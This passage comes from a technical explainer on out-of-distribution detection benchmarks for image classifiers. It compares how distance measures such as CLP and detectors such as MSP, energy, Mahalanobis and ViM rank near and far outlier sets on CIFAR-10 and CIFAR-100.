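D can be a whole dataset or the test images of one class. A CLP of 0 would mean that the networks always assign the outliers to ID classes, and more negative values mean less confusion.

Suppose two networks have the same four labels, with cat and dog as the ID classes and leopard and orange as the outlier classes. For one leopard photograph, the first network gives cat a probability of 0.20 and dog 0.10, and the second gives cat 0.10 and dog 0.04. The averages are 0.15 for cat and 0.07 for dog, so the ID total is 0.22. If two more leopard photographs have totals of 0.05 and 0.03, the mean of the three totals is 0.10 and the CLP is log 0.10, or −2.3. Three photographs of oranges with totals of 0.0005, 0.0010 and 0.0015 have a mean of 0.001 and a CLP of −6.9. These are natural logarithms,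 so each difference of 2.3 in CLP is a factor of ten in probability.

Because the CLP averages the totals before taking the logarithm, a few confusing images can dominate the result. If one of the three oranges had a total of 0.30, the CLP for oranges would rise to −2.3, the same as for leopards. A class of scenes could therefore have a high CLP because a few photographs contain trucks, even if the rest look nothing like CIFAR-10.

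### Leopards, oranges and house numbers

Winkens and colleagues calculated a CLP for each outlier class. The table shows the range from the most distant class to the closest.

| Outlier set | CLP with CIFAR-10 as ID set | CLP with CIFAR-100 as ID set |
|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR set | −7.4 to −0.8 | −4.5 to −2.6 |
| Places365 | −13.1 to −4.0 | −12.1 to −4.4 |
| SVHN | −12.3 to −7.6 | −8.6 to −6.4 |
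| Random noise | −15.7 | −15.1 |

When CIFAR-10 is the ID set, some CIFAR-100 classes are near and others are far. If the logarithms are natural, the networks gave CIFAR-10 labels a probability of about 45% on images from the closest class and 0.06% on images from the most distant. Leopards are near because CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs, while oranges and oak trees are far because it has nothing like them. When the researchers grouped all 486 classes by how often the networks confused them, oranges and apples ended up closer to the house numbers than to the other CIFAR classes.

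The most distant CIFAR-100 class is about as far from CIFAR-10 as the closest SVHN digit, with scores of −7.4 and −7.6 respectively. Winkens and colleagues therefore call the pairing "near and far" when CIFAR-10 is the ID set, and reserve "near" for when CIFAR-100 is the ID set. The measure is asymmetric because every CIFAR-10 class has something similar in CIFAR-100, but many CIFAR-100 classes have no counterpart in CIFAR-10.

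Places365 also overlaps with CIFAR-100 in CLP. Its closest scene class has a CLP of −4.0, well above the most distant CIFAR-100 classes. OpenOOD nevertheless puts all of Places365 in the far group and all of CIFAR-100 in the near group.

When CIFAR-10 is the ID set, AUROC across the CIFAR-100 classes tends to fall as CLP rises. For one class very similar to the training classes, a network with ordinary training did worse than chance. The paper's method, contrastive training, trains a network to match altered copies of the same image and to separate them from all other images. It improved detection most for the near classes, but the improved network still could not distinguish buses and pickup trucks from the automobiles and trucks in its training set. These are also among the pairs that the networks used to compute CLP confused most.

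### A cut between near and far at 6.5

Two years later, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, used CLP to label whole pairings. They calculated it with three 18-layer networks and, ignoring the minus sign, chose a threshold of 6.5 by hand to separate their pairings. A pairing is far if its whole range lies above 6.5, near if its whole range lies below, and "near and far" if the range includes 6.5. The last column applies this rule to their figures. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the MNIST format.

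| ID set | Outlier set | CLP range | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | −4.80 to −3.53 | Near |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | −7.25 to −6.27 | Near and far |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | −7.74 to −4.94 | Near and far |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | −9.08 to −7.52 | Far |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | −7.26 to −7.15 | Far |
| MNIST | KMNIST | −7.29 to −6.88 | Far |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | −7.43 to −7.23 | Far |
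| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | −7.31 to −6.54 | Far |
| KMNIST | MNIST | −6.87 to −6.03 | Near and far |
| KMNIST | FashionMNIST | −7.22 to −6.96 | Far |

The paper does not apply the rule consistently. Its text calls CIFAR-10 against SVHN a far pairing, although the pairing's range crosses the line between near and far. This affects the paper's conclusion that training without class labels can compete with supervised training on far outliers, because the pairing is one of the two colour pairings cited as support. The table also classes FashionMNIST as far from MNIST, whereas OpenOOD v1 classes it as near-OOD.

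Keshtmand and colleagues give the two CIFAR pairings the opposite labels from Winkens and colleagues. One likely reason is that the two papers calculate different ranges. Winkens and colleagues add up the probabilities of all ID classes and report a value for each outlier class, while Keshtmand and colleagues pool all the outliers and report a value for each ID class.

This makes their CLP depend on the number of ID classes. If the networks assign outliers a total probability of 10% across the ID classes, spread evenly, then ten classes get 1% each, for a CLP of −4.6, which is near. A hundred classes get 0.1% each, for a CLP of −6.9, which is far, even though the total confusion is the same.

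Multiplying their values by the number of classes roughly corrects for this. For SVHN, the total ID probability is then between 0.7% and 1.9% with CIFAR-10 and between 1.1% and 5.4% with CIFAR-100. By total confusion, SVHN is probably at least as close to CIFAR-100 as to CIFAR-10, although it looks farther from CIFAR-100 in the table. SVHN is also closer to CIFAR-100 in the ranges from Winkens and colleagues.

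### What the CLP depends on

To calculate a CLP, researchers need labelled outlier images for both training and testing. They can use it to describe a benchmark, but not to predict how far future unknown images will be from the training set. Winkens and colleagues did not calculate values for Tiny ImageNet, Textures or MNIST, which are three of the six outlier sets for CIFAR-10 in the standard benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5.

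The values also depend on the networks used to compute them. Winkens and colleagues caution that their networks could distinguish the far datasets from CIFAR almost perfectly, so the order among those datasets is only as reliable as the networks' estimates of very small probabilities. A CLP of −12, for example, corresponds to a probability of about six in a million. Longer training or a different architecture could plausibly change that estimate severalfold without changing any predicted label. Values near the top of the scale are more reliable because the networks make real errors there.

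The measured distance also depends on the other classes in the training set. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the CIFAR-100 bus class can take probability away from the CIFAR-10 truck class when the networks classify a street scene. Removing CIFAR-100 from the combined training set might therefore bring Places365 closer to CIFAR-10. Winkens and colleagues write that they would ideally train on a dataset representative of all possible images and that their five datasets are an approximation.

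CLP also does not separate semantic shift from covariate shift, because a low value means that a trained network can tell the sets apart by any cue. If every leopard photograph had a blue tint, for example, the networks could learn to recognise leopards by the tint, and the CLP would be low despite the similarity to cats.

A detector has a harder task because it hasn't seen the outliers. Random noise has the lowest CLP of all the outlier sets that Winkens and colleagues used, but in one of their experiments, a CIFAR-100 classifier with ordinary training separated it from CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 53.9%, barely better than guessing. After contrastive training and a small change to the training labels, the AUROC was 99.9%. The distance between the datasets was the same in both tests, so CLP alone can't predict how hard an outlier set will be for a particular detector.

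### Extreme-OOD

Papers from 2026 add an extreme-OOD group beyond far. In *ICONIC-444*, the ID images show food items such as almonds or grains of wheat, photographed in free fall against a blue background. Other foods are near-OOD, non-food objects such as glass and stones are far-OOD, and ordinary photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures are extreme-OOD. For ImageNet classifiers, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses MNIST and FashionMNIST as the extreme group, describing them as visually and structurally distant.

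The PRISM paper extends the category to CIFAR and medical images, while keeping the official near and far groups. MIDOG, which appears in two rows of the table, contains microscope images of tissue.

| ID set | Far-OOD | Extreme-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | MIDOG, ICONIC-444 |
| ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | MNIST, FashionMNIST |
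| ICONIC-444 foods | ICONIC-444 non-food objects | ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365, Textures |
| MIDOG | Two sets of cell images | Surgical video, ImageNet, iNaturalist, Textures |

Textures is labeled far when the classifier is trained on CIFAR and extreme when it is trained on food or tissue images. MNIST is labeled far for CIFAR and extreme for ImageNet. The labels therefore depend on both the training set and the outlier set, and "extreme" has no fixed threshold.

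Extreme outliers can be hard to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Krumpl and colleagues report an MSP AUROC of 81.4% on ICONIC-444, below its 87.2% on CIFAR-100, a near set. PRISM and two other detectors that use activations from several layers of the same network reached 100% on ICONIC-444.

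## How much harder are near classes than digits and textures?

For CIFAR-10 classifiers, nearly all detectors do worse on near outliers than on digits, textures and scenes, usually by two to six percentage points of AUROC. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the answer depends on the detector. Several common ones, including MSP, do better on photographs of unfamiliar objects than on the far sets, although a person would find a handwritten digit much easier to tell apart from CIFAR images. All the figures below are for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR. Two of the methods, including outlier exposure, also train on outlier images from ImageNet.

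### Average scores for the two groups

Zhang and colleagues ran twenty detectors on their three ResNet-18 networks for each ID set. The table gives the average near and far AUROCs, in percent, for eight of the detectors. The relative Mahalanobis detector is a variant of the Mahalanobis detector that also fits a single Gaussian to all training images and corrects for an image's distance from it. A positive gap means the near sets are harder.

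| Detector | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | Gap | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | +2.70 | 80.27 | 77.76 | −2.51 |
| Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | +3.58 | 81.05 | 79.67 | −1.38 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | +3.63 | 80.91 | 79.77 | −1.14 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | +5.09 | 79.90 | 79.28 | −0.62 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64 | 92.96 | +2.32 | 80.18 | 82.40 | +2.22 |
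| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | +2.40 | 80.15 | 82.92 | +2.77 |
| ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | +4.80 | 74.98 | 81.70 | +6.72 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | +5.52 | 58.69 | 69.39 | +10.70 |

On CIFAR-10, 19 of the 20 detectors do worse on the near sets than on the far sets, and for 16 of them the gap is between 2.0 and 5.9 points. The exception is RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of the features before computing a score. It does 3.6 points better on the near sets, but its average on the far sets has a standard deviation of 5.1 points across networks, so this result means little.

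A gap of a few points in AUROC can correspond to a large difference in false alarms. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reprints the FPR@95 figures from OpenOOD v1.5. To catch 95% of the outliers, MSP wrongly flags an average of 48% of CIFAR-10 images on the near sets and 32% on the far sets. The energy score wrongly flags 61% and 42%.

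### The reversal on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, nine of the twenty detectors have a higher average on the near sets than on the far sets, the reverse of the usual order. These nine include the first four detectors in the table, which use only the logits or the probabilities computed from them. The other four in the table use distances or directions in the features, and all four have a lower average on the near sets.

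This division does not hold for all twenty. SHE compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, but it does 2.0 points better on the near sets. ASH removes small activations from the features and computes a score from the resulting logits, and it does 2.4 points better on the far sets.

Zhang and colleagues treat "near" as equivalent to "hard" and "far" as equivalent to "easy". Their results support this for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, where the far group is harder for MSP. FPR@95 gives the same order, with MSP wrongly flagging 55% of CIFAR-100 images when tested against the near sets and 59% against the far sets.

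All detectors in the table do worse with CIFAR-100 as the ID set than with CIFAR-10. MSP's average falls by 7.8 points on the near sets and 13.0 points on the far sets, and the second, larger drop explains its reversal. The nearest-neighbour detector loses about 10.5 points in both groups, so its gap barely changes. ViM loses more on the near sets (13.7 points) than on the far sets (11.8 points), which widens its gap.

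Outlier exposure has the paper's largest reversal on CIFAR-100, scoring 88.3% on the near sets and only 81.4% on the far sets. On CIFAR-10 it scores higher on the far sets, as expected (96.0%, compared with 94.8% on the near sets). Its training outliers are mostly photographs of objects, so they resemble the near sets much more than they resemble digits. This gives the method an advantage on the near sets that detectors without training outliers don't have.

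### Scores on each outlier set

The group averages combine datasets with quite different scores. Zhang and colleagues publish the individual results in an online spreadsheet, and Park and colleagues reprint them for 13 detectors. The next table gives the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID set.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
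| MSP | 87.2 | 88.9 | 92.6 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Maximum logit | 86.3 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 91.7 | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Energy | 86.4 | 88.8 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
| ODIN | 82.2 | 83.6 | 95.2 | 84.6 | 86.9 | 85.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.7 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 91.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 88.8 | 90.8 | 93.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| ViM | 87.8 | 89.6 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.6 | 84.8 | 90.1 | 91.2 | 92.7 | 84.9 |

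CIFAR-100 is the hardest outlier set for all eight detectors, which fits the near label. Places365 fits the far label less well, because seven of the eight detectors score within one point of their Tiny ImageNet results on it. Most of the gap between the near and far groups therefore comes from MNIST, SVHN and Textures.

The easiest far set is MNIST for six of the eight detectors and Textures for the other two, ViM and Mahalanobis. ODIN scores 10.7 points higher on MNIST than on SVHN, although both are far sets of digits, and its SVHN score is only one point above its score on Tiny ImageNet, a near set.

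With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the order of the columns changes more from row to row.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.5 | 82.1 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 77.3 | 79.2 |
| Maximum logit | 79.2 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 78.4 | 79.8 |
| Energy | 79.1 | 82.8 | 79.2 | 82.0 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
| ODIN | 78.2 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 74.5 | 79.3 | 79.5 |
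| Nearest neighbour | 77.0 | 83.3 | 82.4 | 84.2 | 83.7 | 79.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 77.8 | 82.6 | 79.7 | 84.9 | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| ViM | 72.2 | 77.8 | 81.9 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 75.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.9 | 61.5 | 67.5 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 63.2 |

The hardest set is now MNIST for MSP, Textures for the maximum logit and energy, SVHN for ODIN, and CIFAR-10 for the other four. CIFAR-10 is the hardest outlier set for only six of the 13 detectors that Park and colleagues list.

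Much of the reversal on CIFAR-100 comes from Tiny ImageNet, which is the easiest of the six sets for MSP, the maximum logit and energy. If CIFAR-10 were the only near set, MSP would still do slightly better on near outliers than on far ones (78.5% and 77.8%), but the maximum logit, energy and ODIN would do better on far outliers, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, scores can differ more between the two near sets than between the near and far groups. The nearest-neighbour detector scores 6.3 points higher on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, while its scores on the near and far groups differ by 2.2 points. The difference between the near sets is also the larger one for every other detector in the table except ViM and Mahalanobis. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, all eight detectors again score higher on Tiny ImageNet than on the other near set, but only by 1.2 to 2.4 points.

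Two detectors outside the table have much more extreme scores. One is a version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines distances from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, it scores 99.2% on MNIST but 52.5% on Places365, which is close to chance. With CIFAR-100, it scores 98.2% on MNIST and 42.3% on Places365, which is below chance. The other is the Gram detector, which measures how activations within a layer occur together. It scores 95.6% on SVHN and 46.4% on Places365 with CIFAR-100 as the ID set.

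### Gaps compared with the variation between runs

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights and training order give somewhat different scores, so a small gap could be due to chance. The standard deviation of the gap is at most the sum of the standard deviations that Zhang and colleagues report for the near and far averages. For MSP on CIFAR-100, these are 0.11 for near and 0.44 for far, so the gap has a standard deviation of at most 0.55 points. The reversal of 2.51 points is 4.6 times that limit.

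With three networks, a gap must be at least about 2.5 times its standard deviation for a t-test at the 5% level to rule out a gap of zero. The next table applies the cautious estimate to seven CIFAR-100 results.

| Detector | Gap | Largest possible standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −2.51 | 0.55 | 4.6 |
| Maximum logit | −1.38 | 0.64 | 2.2 |
| ODIN | −0.62 | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Energy | −1.14 | 0.69 | 1.7 |
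| Relative Mahalanobis | +2.77 | 0.53 | 5.2 |
| Mahalanobis | +10.70 | 1.48 | 7.2 |
| ViM | +6.72 | 0.75 | 9.0 |

MSP and the three detectors with a positive gap pass the test, but the maximum logit, ODIN and energy do not. The estimate may be too strict for these three, because a network that does well on one group may also do well on the other, which would make the gap vary less than estimated. Their reversals are plausible but small. Outlier exposure passes easily, with a reversal of 6.9 points and a standard deviation of at most 1.6.

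The far averages usually vary more between networks than the near averages, often because of MNIST. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, MSP's AUROC has a standard deviation of 1.9 points on MNIST, compared with 0.3 on Places365. Other detectors vary most on other sets. Mahalanobis averages 70.7% on SVHN with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so its AUROC on a single network could be anywhere from the low sixties to the high seventies.

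The choice of far sets adds uncertainty beyond the variation between networks, and it can change a gap by more than retraining would. ODIN's reversal on CIFAR-100 would grow from 0.6 to 2.1 points if MNIST were left out of the far group, and would become a normal gap of 1.0 point if SVHN were left out instead.

The twenty detectors also share the same three CIFAR-100 networks. If those networks give unusually confident predictions on digits, MSP, energy and the maximum logit will all do poorly on MNIST, so the nine reversals are not independent observations. Methods that change the training use separate networks, and some of them also score higher on near datasets than on far ones. Outlier exposure does, as does a method that trains two classifiers on the same features and makes them disagree on training outliers (77.1% near and 74.7% far). CIDER, which trains the network to pack the features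 of each class tightly together, follows the usual pattern and scores 7.4 points higher on far datasets than on near ones.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the reverse

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 can each supply the outliers for a classifier trained on the other. The two tests use nearly the same images and differ only in the training set. Most detectors do much better when the classifier is trained on CIFAR-10 than when it is trained on CIFAR-100.

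| Detector | CIFAR-10 as ID set | CIFAR-100 as ID set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHE | 80.3 | 78.2 | 2.2 |
| ODIN | 82.2 | 78.2 | 4.0 |
| Energy | 86.4 | 79.1 | 7.3 |
| MSP | 87.2 | 78.5 | 8.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 88.8 | 77.8 | 11.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.7 | 77.0 | 12.7 |
| ViM | 87.8 | 72.2 | 15.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.6 | 55.9 | 27.7 |

Of the 13 detectors whose results Park and colleagues reprint, only ASH does better with CIFAR-100 as the ID set (76.5%) than with CIFAR-10 (74.1%). It is also the weakest of the 13 with CIFAR-10.

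The asymmetry fits the class distances measured by Winkens and colleagues, who found far classes only when CIFAR-10 was the ID set. The CIFAR-100 classifiers also make more errors on their own test images, and a detector is less able to identify ID images as ID when the classifier has low confidence in them. The scores alone don't show how much each effect contributes.

The ranking of the 13 detectors also depends on which dataset is the ID set. The nearest-neighbour detector ranks first with CIFAR-10 but ninth with CIFAR-100, and ViM drops from third to twelfth, while the maximum logit rises from eighth to first. When set to catch 95% of the outliers, the nearest-neighbour detector wrongly flags 38% of the ID images with CIFAR-10 and 73% with CIFAR-100. A paper that reports results for only one ID set could therefore recommend a detector that does poorly with the other.

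### Results from 2026

Three papers from 2026 add new results on the same outlier sets. Two of them propose new detectors and the third trains new networks.

BBAS, a detector by Yahiaoui and colleagues, uses the networks that OpenOOD distributes. It divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the minimum and maximum of many internal measurements for each cluster, such as the share of positions at which a given filter is active. For a new image, it counts the measurements that fall outside the ranges of each cluster in the predicted class and keeps the lowest count. With default settings, its gap is 3.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.6 points on CIFAR-100.

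The same paper also varies which layers supply the measurements. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the results are as follows.

| Layers used | Near | Far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final features | 79.62 | 83.48 | +3.86 |
| Also the last convolutional layer of each block | 77.73 | 84.74 | +7.01 |
| Last two | 77.45 | 88.03 | +10.58 |
| Last three | 77.05 | 90.01 | +12.96 |
| Last four | 76.21 | 89.91 | +13.70 |

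The gap more than triples even though the networks and outlier sets are the same in every row. Extra layers help with digits, textures and scenes but hurt slightly with unfamiliar objects. On CIFAR-10, they widen the gap only from 2.5 to 4.8 points.

Park and colleagues propose FOLD, which measures how sharply the energy score curves around an image's features after partly removing differences in their overall size. Its far scores exceed its near scores by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points on CIFAR-100. The exponent α controls how much of the size differences to remove. In a variant that also limits very large activations, they set α either with validation outliers or automatically from ID images alone. On CIFAR-100, the version tuned on outliers scores 80.4% on near sets and 83.1% on far sets, while the automatic version scores 80.3% and 79.0%. Changing only α therefore makes the near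 sets 1.3 points easier than the far sets, instead of 2.8 points harder.

The paper describes curvature in the features as rising steadily from ID images to near and then far outliers. The trace, which adds up the curvature in all directions, follows this pattern for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100, where it is 0.55 for ID images, 1.39 for near outliers and 1.26 for far outliers. Of the six outlier sets, Tiny ImageNet has the highest trace and MNIST the lowest, and these are also the easiest and hardest sets, respectively, for MSP. The paper's other measure, the curvature in the steepest direction, does rise from near to far outliers, so whether far outliers are more unusual inside the network depends on the measure used.

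Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 networks on the OpenOOD splits, five for each combination of ID set and training loss. They compared cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, with three others. Average precision loss trains each class score to rank images of that class above all others. Prototype loss pulls features towards a learned centre for each class. Triplet loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. For the triplet networks, the detector uses the distance to the closest training image. For the others, it uses the class probabilities, usually their entropy, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes.

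| Training loss | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | Gap | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 | 90.98 | +2.75 | 80.94 | 80.46 | −0.48 |
| Average precision | 88.80 | 92.34 | +3.54 | 79.32 | 77.68 | −1.64 |
| Prototype | 87.87 | 91.28 | +3.41 | 79.95 | 79.85 | −0.10 |
| Triplet | 88.85 | 92.25 | +3.40 | 76.95 | 80.50 | +3.55 |

The CIFAR-10 result holds up well, since all four losses and both new detectors give gaps close to those in OpenOOD v1.5. The CIFAR-100 result holds up less well. Triplet loss, whose detector uses distances, gives the usual gap, but the three losses with probability-based detectors do not.

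On CIFAR-100, however, the near and far averages for cross-entropy and prototype loss are too close to show which group is harder. The gaps are smaller than the standard deviations of the far averages, which are 0.75 and 1.42 points. The reversal is clearer for average precision loss, but its far average varies by 1.15 points between runs, so the evidence is only moderate.

The cross-entropy networks of Genç and colleagues come closest to repeating the MSP experiment. Their near average on CIFAR-100 is within a point of the OpenOOD result, but their far average is 2.7 points higher, which removes most of the reversal. Genç and colleagues trained new networks, used entropy instead of MSP as the detector, and set a slightly lower learning rate, so it isn't clear which change raised the far score. Running MSP on the new networks would help show whether MSP's 2.5-point reversal is typical of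 CIFAR-100 classifiers or partly due to the particular three networks that OpenOOD trained.

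## Why do detectors rank differently on house numbers, textures and near classes?

Detectors rank differently because they use different parts of a network's response to an image. Logit-based scores flag an image when no known class stands out, so they suit objects that fall between two classes. Feature-based scores seem to suit textures because they flag images whose features lie far from those of the training images, even when the classifier is confident. House numbers are a special case because models of raw pixels can assign them a higher likelihood than the images they were trained on. Experiments support parts of this account, but many explanations for a particular outlier set are conjectures that researchers made after seeing the scores.

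### Scores from the logits

The maximum logit and energy scores, written so that higher means more unfamiliar, are

$$S_{\max}(x) = -\max_k z_k, \qquad S_{\mathrm{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

MSP combines the two quantities, since

$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

MSP depends only on the differences between logits. For example, an image with logits 8, 5 and 3 and an image with logits 3, 0 and −2 both have an MSP of 0.95, but their energy scores are −8.1 and −3.1. The second image's higher energy score marks it as much less familiar because its logits are all lower.

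An image that resembles two classes can have the opposite effect. If an image of a pickup truck has logits of 8 for automobile, 8 for truck and 0 for cat, its MSP is only 0.50, but its energy score of −8.7 makes it look more familiar than either image above. Energy should therefore do better on images with little evidence for any class, and MSP on images that strongly resemble two classes.

ODIN changes both the softmax and the image:

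$$p_T(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \log p_T(\hat{y} \mid x)\right)$$

Here ŷ is the predicted class and T is the temperature, often 1,000. ODIN moves each of the image's 3,072 values by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the probability of ŷ, then runs the network again. The score is one minus the new maximum probability. ODIN relies on this change raising that probability more for ID images than for outliers.

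At a high temperature, the maximum probability over K classes is approximately

$$\max_k p_T(k \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where z̄ is the average logit. ODIN then ranks images by how far the top logit lies above the average, whereas MSP depends mostly on its lead over the closest competitors. Logits of 6, 5 and −5 give an MSP of 0.73 and a lead over the average of 4. Logits of 4, 1 and 1 give an MSP of 0.91 and a lead over the average of 2. MSP finds the first image less familiar, and ODIN finds the second less familiar.

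This could explain why ODIN does worse than MSP on CIFAR-100 outliers with a CIFAR-10 classifier, since many of those images resemble more than one class. This is a conjecture, because the scores combine the effects of the temperature and the changed image.

### Distances and residuals in the features

The Mahalanobis detector uses the feature vector h. It calculates the mean μ<sub>k</sub> of the training features in each class and one covariance matrix Σ for the spread within classes:

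$$M_k(x) = (h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k), \qquad S(x) = \min_k M_k(x)$$

The inverse matrix divides each squared deviation by the usual variance in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the distance if the standard deviation is 1, but 100 if it is 0.2.

Small deviations in many directions can hide a new class. Suppose ResNet-18's 512 features follow Gaussian distributions and 500 directions carry no information about the class. These directions add about 500 to the distance of every ID image, with a standard deviation of about 32. If an unfamiliar animal adds only 20 in the other 12 directions, that increase is smaller than the random variation.

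Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis detector for this problem in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). It subtracts a background distance M<sub>0</sub>, calculated from the mean and covariance of all training images together:

$$S(x) = \min_k M_k(x) - M_0(x)$$

A direction in which all classes have the same mean and spread adds equally to both distances and cancels out, leaving only the directions that distinguish the classes.

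The nearest-neighbour detector makes no Gaussian assumption. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the n-th closest training image:

$$S(x) = \lVert \hat{h}(x) - \hat{h}_{(n)} \rVert, \qquad \hat{h} = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

A class can form several separate clusters without the detector scoring the space around each one as unfamiliar. Scaling the vector removes any information in its length.

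ViM adds a residual to the energy score. If P projects the features onto the main directions of variation in the training set, the residual is the length of the part that the projection leaves out:

$$r(x) = \lVert h - Ph \rVert, \qquad S(x) = \alpha\, r(x) - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The constant α scales the residual r so that its average over the training images equals the average maximum logit. The original method treats αr as the logit of an extra class and uses that class's softmax probability as the score. This score ranks images in the same order as the formula above.

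### Two outliers and a decision boundary

A made-up example with two features, h₁ and h₂, shows how these scores can disagree. Cats have an average feature vector of (−2, 0) and dogs of (2, 0). Within each class, the standard deviation is 1 along h₁ and 0.2 along h₂, so the training images' feature vectors lie close to a horizontal line. The classifier uses only h₁, with logits of −2h₁ for cat and 2h₁ for dog, so its decision boundary is at h₁ = 0.

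Outlier A is at (2.5, 2), far above the line but on the confident side of the boundary. Its logits are −5 and 5, so its MSP is 0.99995. Its squared Mahalanobis distance from the dog centre is 0.5²/1² + 2²/0.2² = 100.25, far outside the usual range.

Moving the outlier to (0, 0) gives outlier B, which lies on the line, halfway between the classes. Both logits are 0, so its MSP is 0.50. Its squared distance from either centre is only 4, which is not unusual for a real cat or dog.

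The table gives the unfamiliarity scores. Each detector's limit is the approximate threshold that accepts 95% of cats and dogs, assuming Gaussian features.

| Detector | Limit | Outlier A | Outlier B | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − MSP | 0.15 | 0.00005 | 0.50 | B |
| Energy | −1.0 | −5.0 | −0.7 | B |
| Mahalanobis | 5.6 | 100.3 | 4.0 | A |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2.6 | −1.0 | 4.0 | B |
| ViM | 6.5 | 45.6 | −0.7 | A |

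The relative Mahalanobis detector agrees with MSP because the second feature has the same spread in both classes and cancels out. The cancellation helps it detect B but hides what is unusual about A. The energy score flags B only because both of B's logits are low. It would not flag B if both were high, as they are for the pickup truck.

### Adding one term at a time

Scores on the real outlier sets can partly test this explanation. Relative Mahalanobis differs from Mahalanobis only by the background distance, and ViM differs from energy only by the residual. Both detectors in each pair use the same networks, so the difference between their AUROCs measures the effect of the added term. The next table lists these differences, and the difference between energy and MSP, in percentage points, calculated from the OpenOOD results that Park and colleagues reprint.

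| ID set and change | Other CIFAR | Tiny ImageNet | MNIST | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: MSP to energy | −0.8 | −0.1 | +1.7 | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-10: add residual to energy | +1.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +5.7 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10: subtract background distance | +5.2 | +6.0 | +3.1 | +0.7 | −0.5 | +6.6 |
| CIFAR-100: MSP to energy | +0.6 | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.6 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
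| CIFAR-100: add residual to energy | −6.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | +1.1 | +7.6 | −3.7 |
| CIFAR-100: subtract background distance | +21.9 | +21.1 | +12.3 | +14.2 | +7.4 | +20.3 |

With both ID sets, the residual helps most on Textures. With CIFAR-100, it makes detection worse on the near sets. Textures therefore behave more like outlier A, whose features lie outside the main directions, and unfamiliar objects behave more like outlier B. The background distance instead helps least on Textures and most on the near sets and Places365, so scenes again behave like near outliers even though they are labeled far.

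Switching from MSP to energy makes the largest difference on digits, at least with CIFAR-100, adding more than three points on both MNIST and SVHN. This fits the idea that digits provide weak evidence for every class, but the table doesn't prove it because it includes no logit measurements.

### The length of the feature vector

Park and colleagues also tested the effect of feature vector length. Lengthening a vector without changing its direction increases the logits roughly in proportion, which pushes the highest softmax probability towards 100%. When they scaled all vectors to length 1 before calculating MSP, its average AUROC over the six outlier sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, rose from 89.8% to 92.0%. This is almost the same as the nearest-neighbour detector's 92.2%, so much of that detector's advantage over MSP on CIFAR-10 may come from ignoring length rather than from measuring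 distances.

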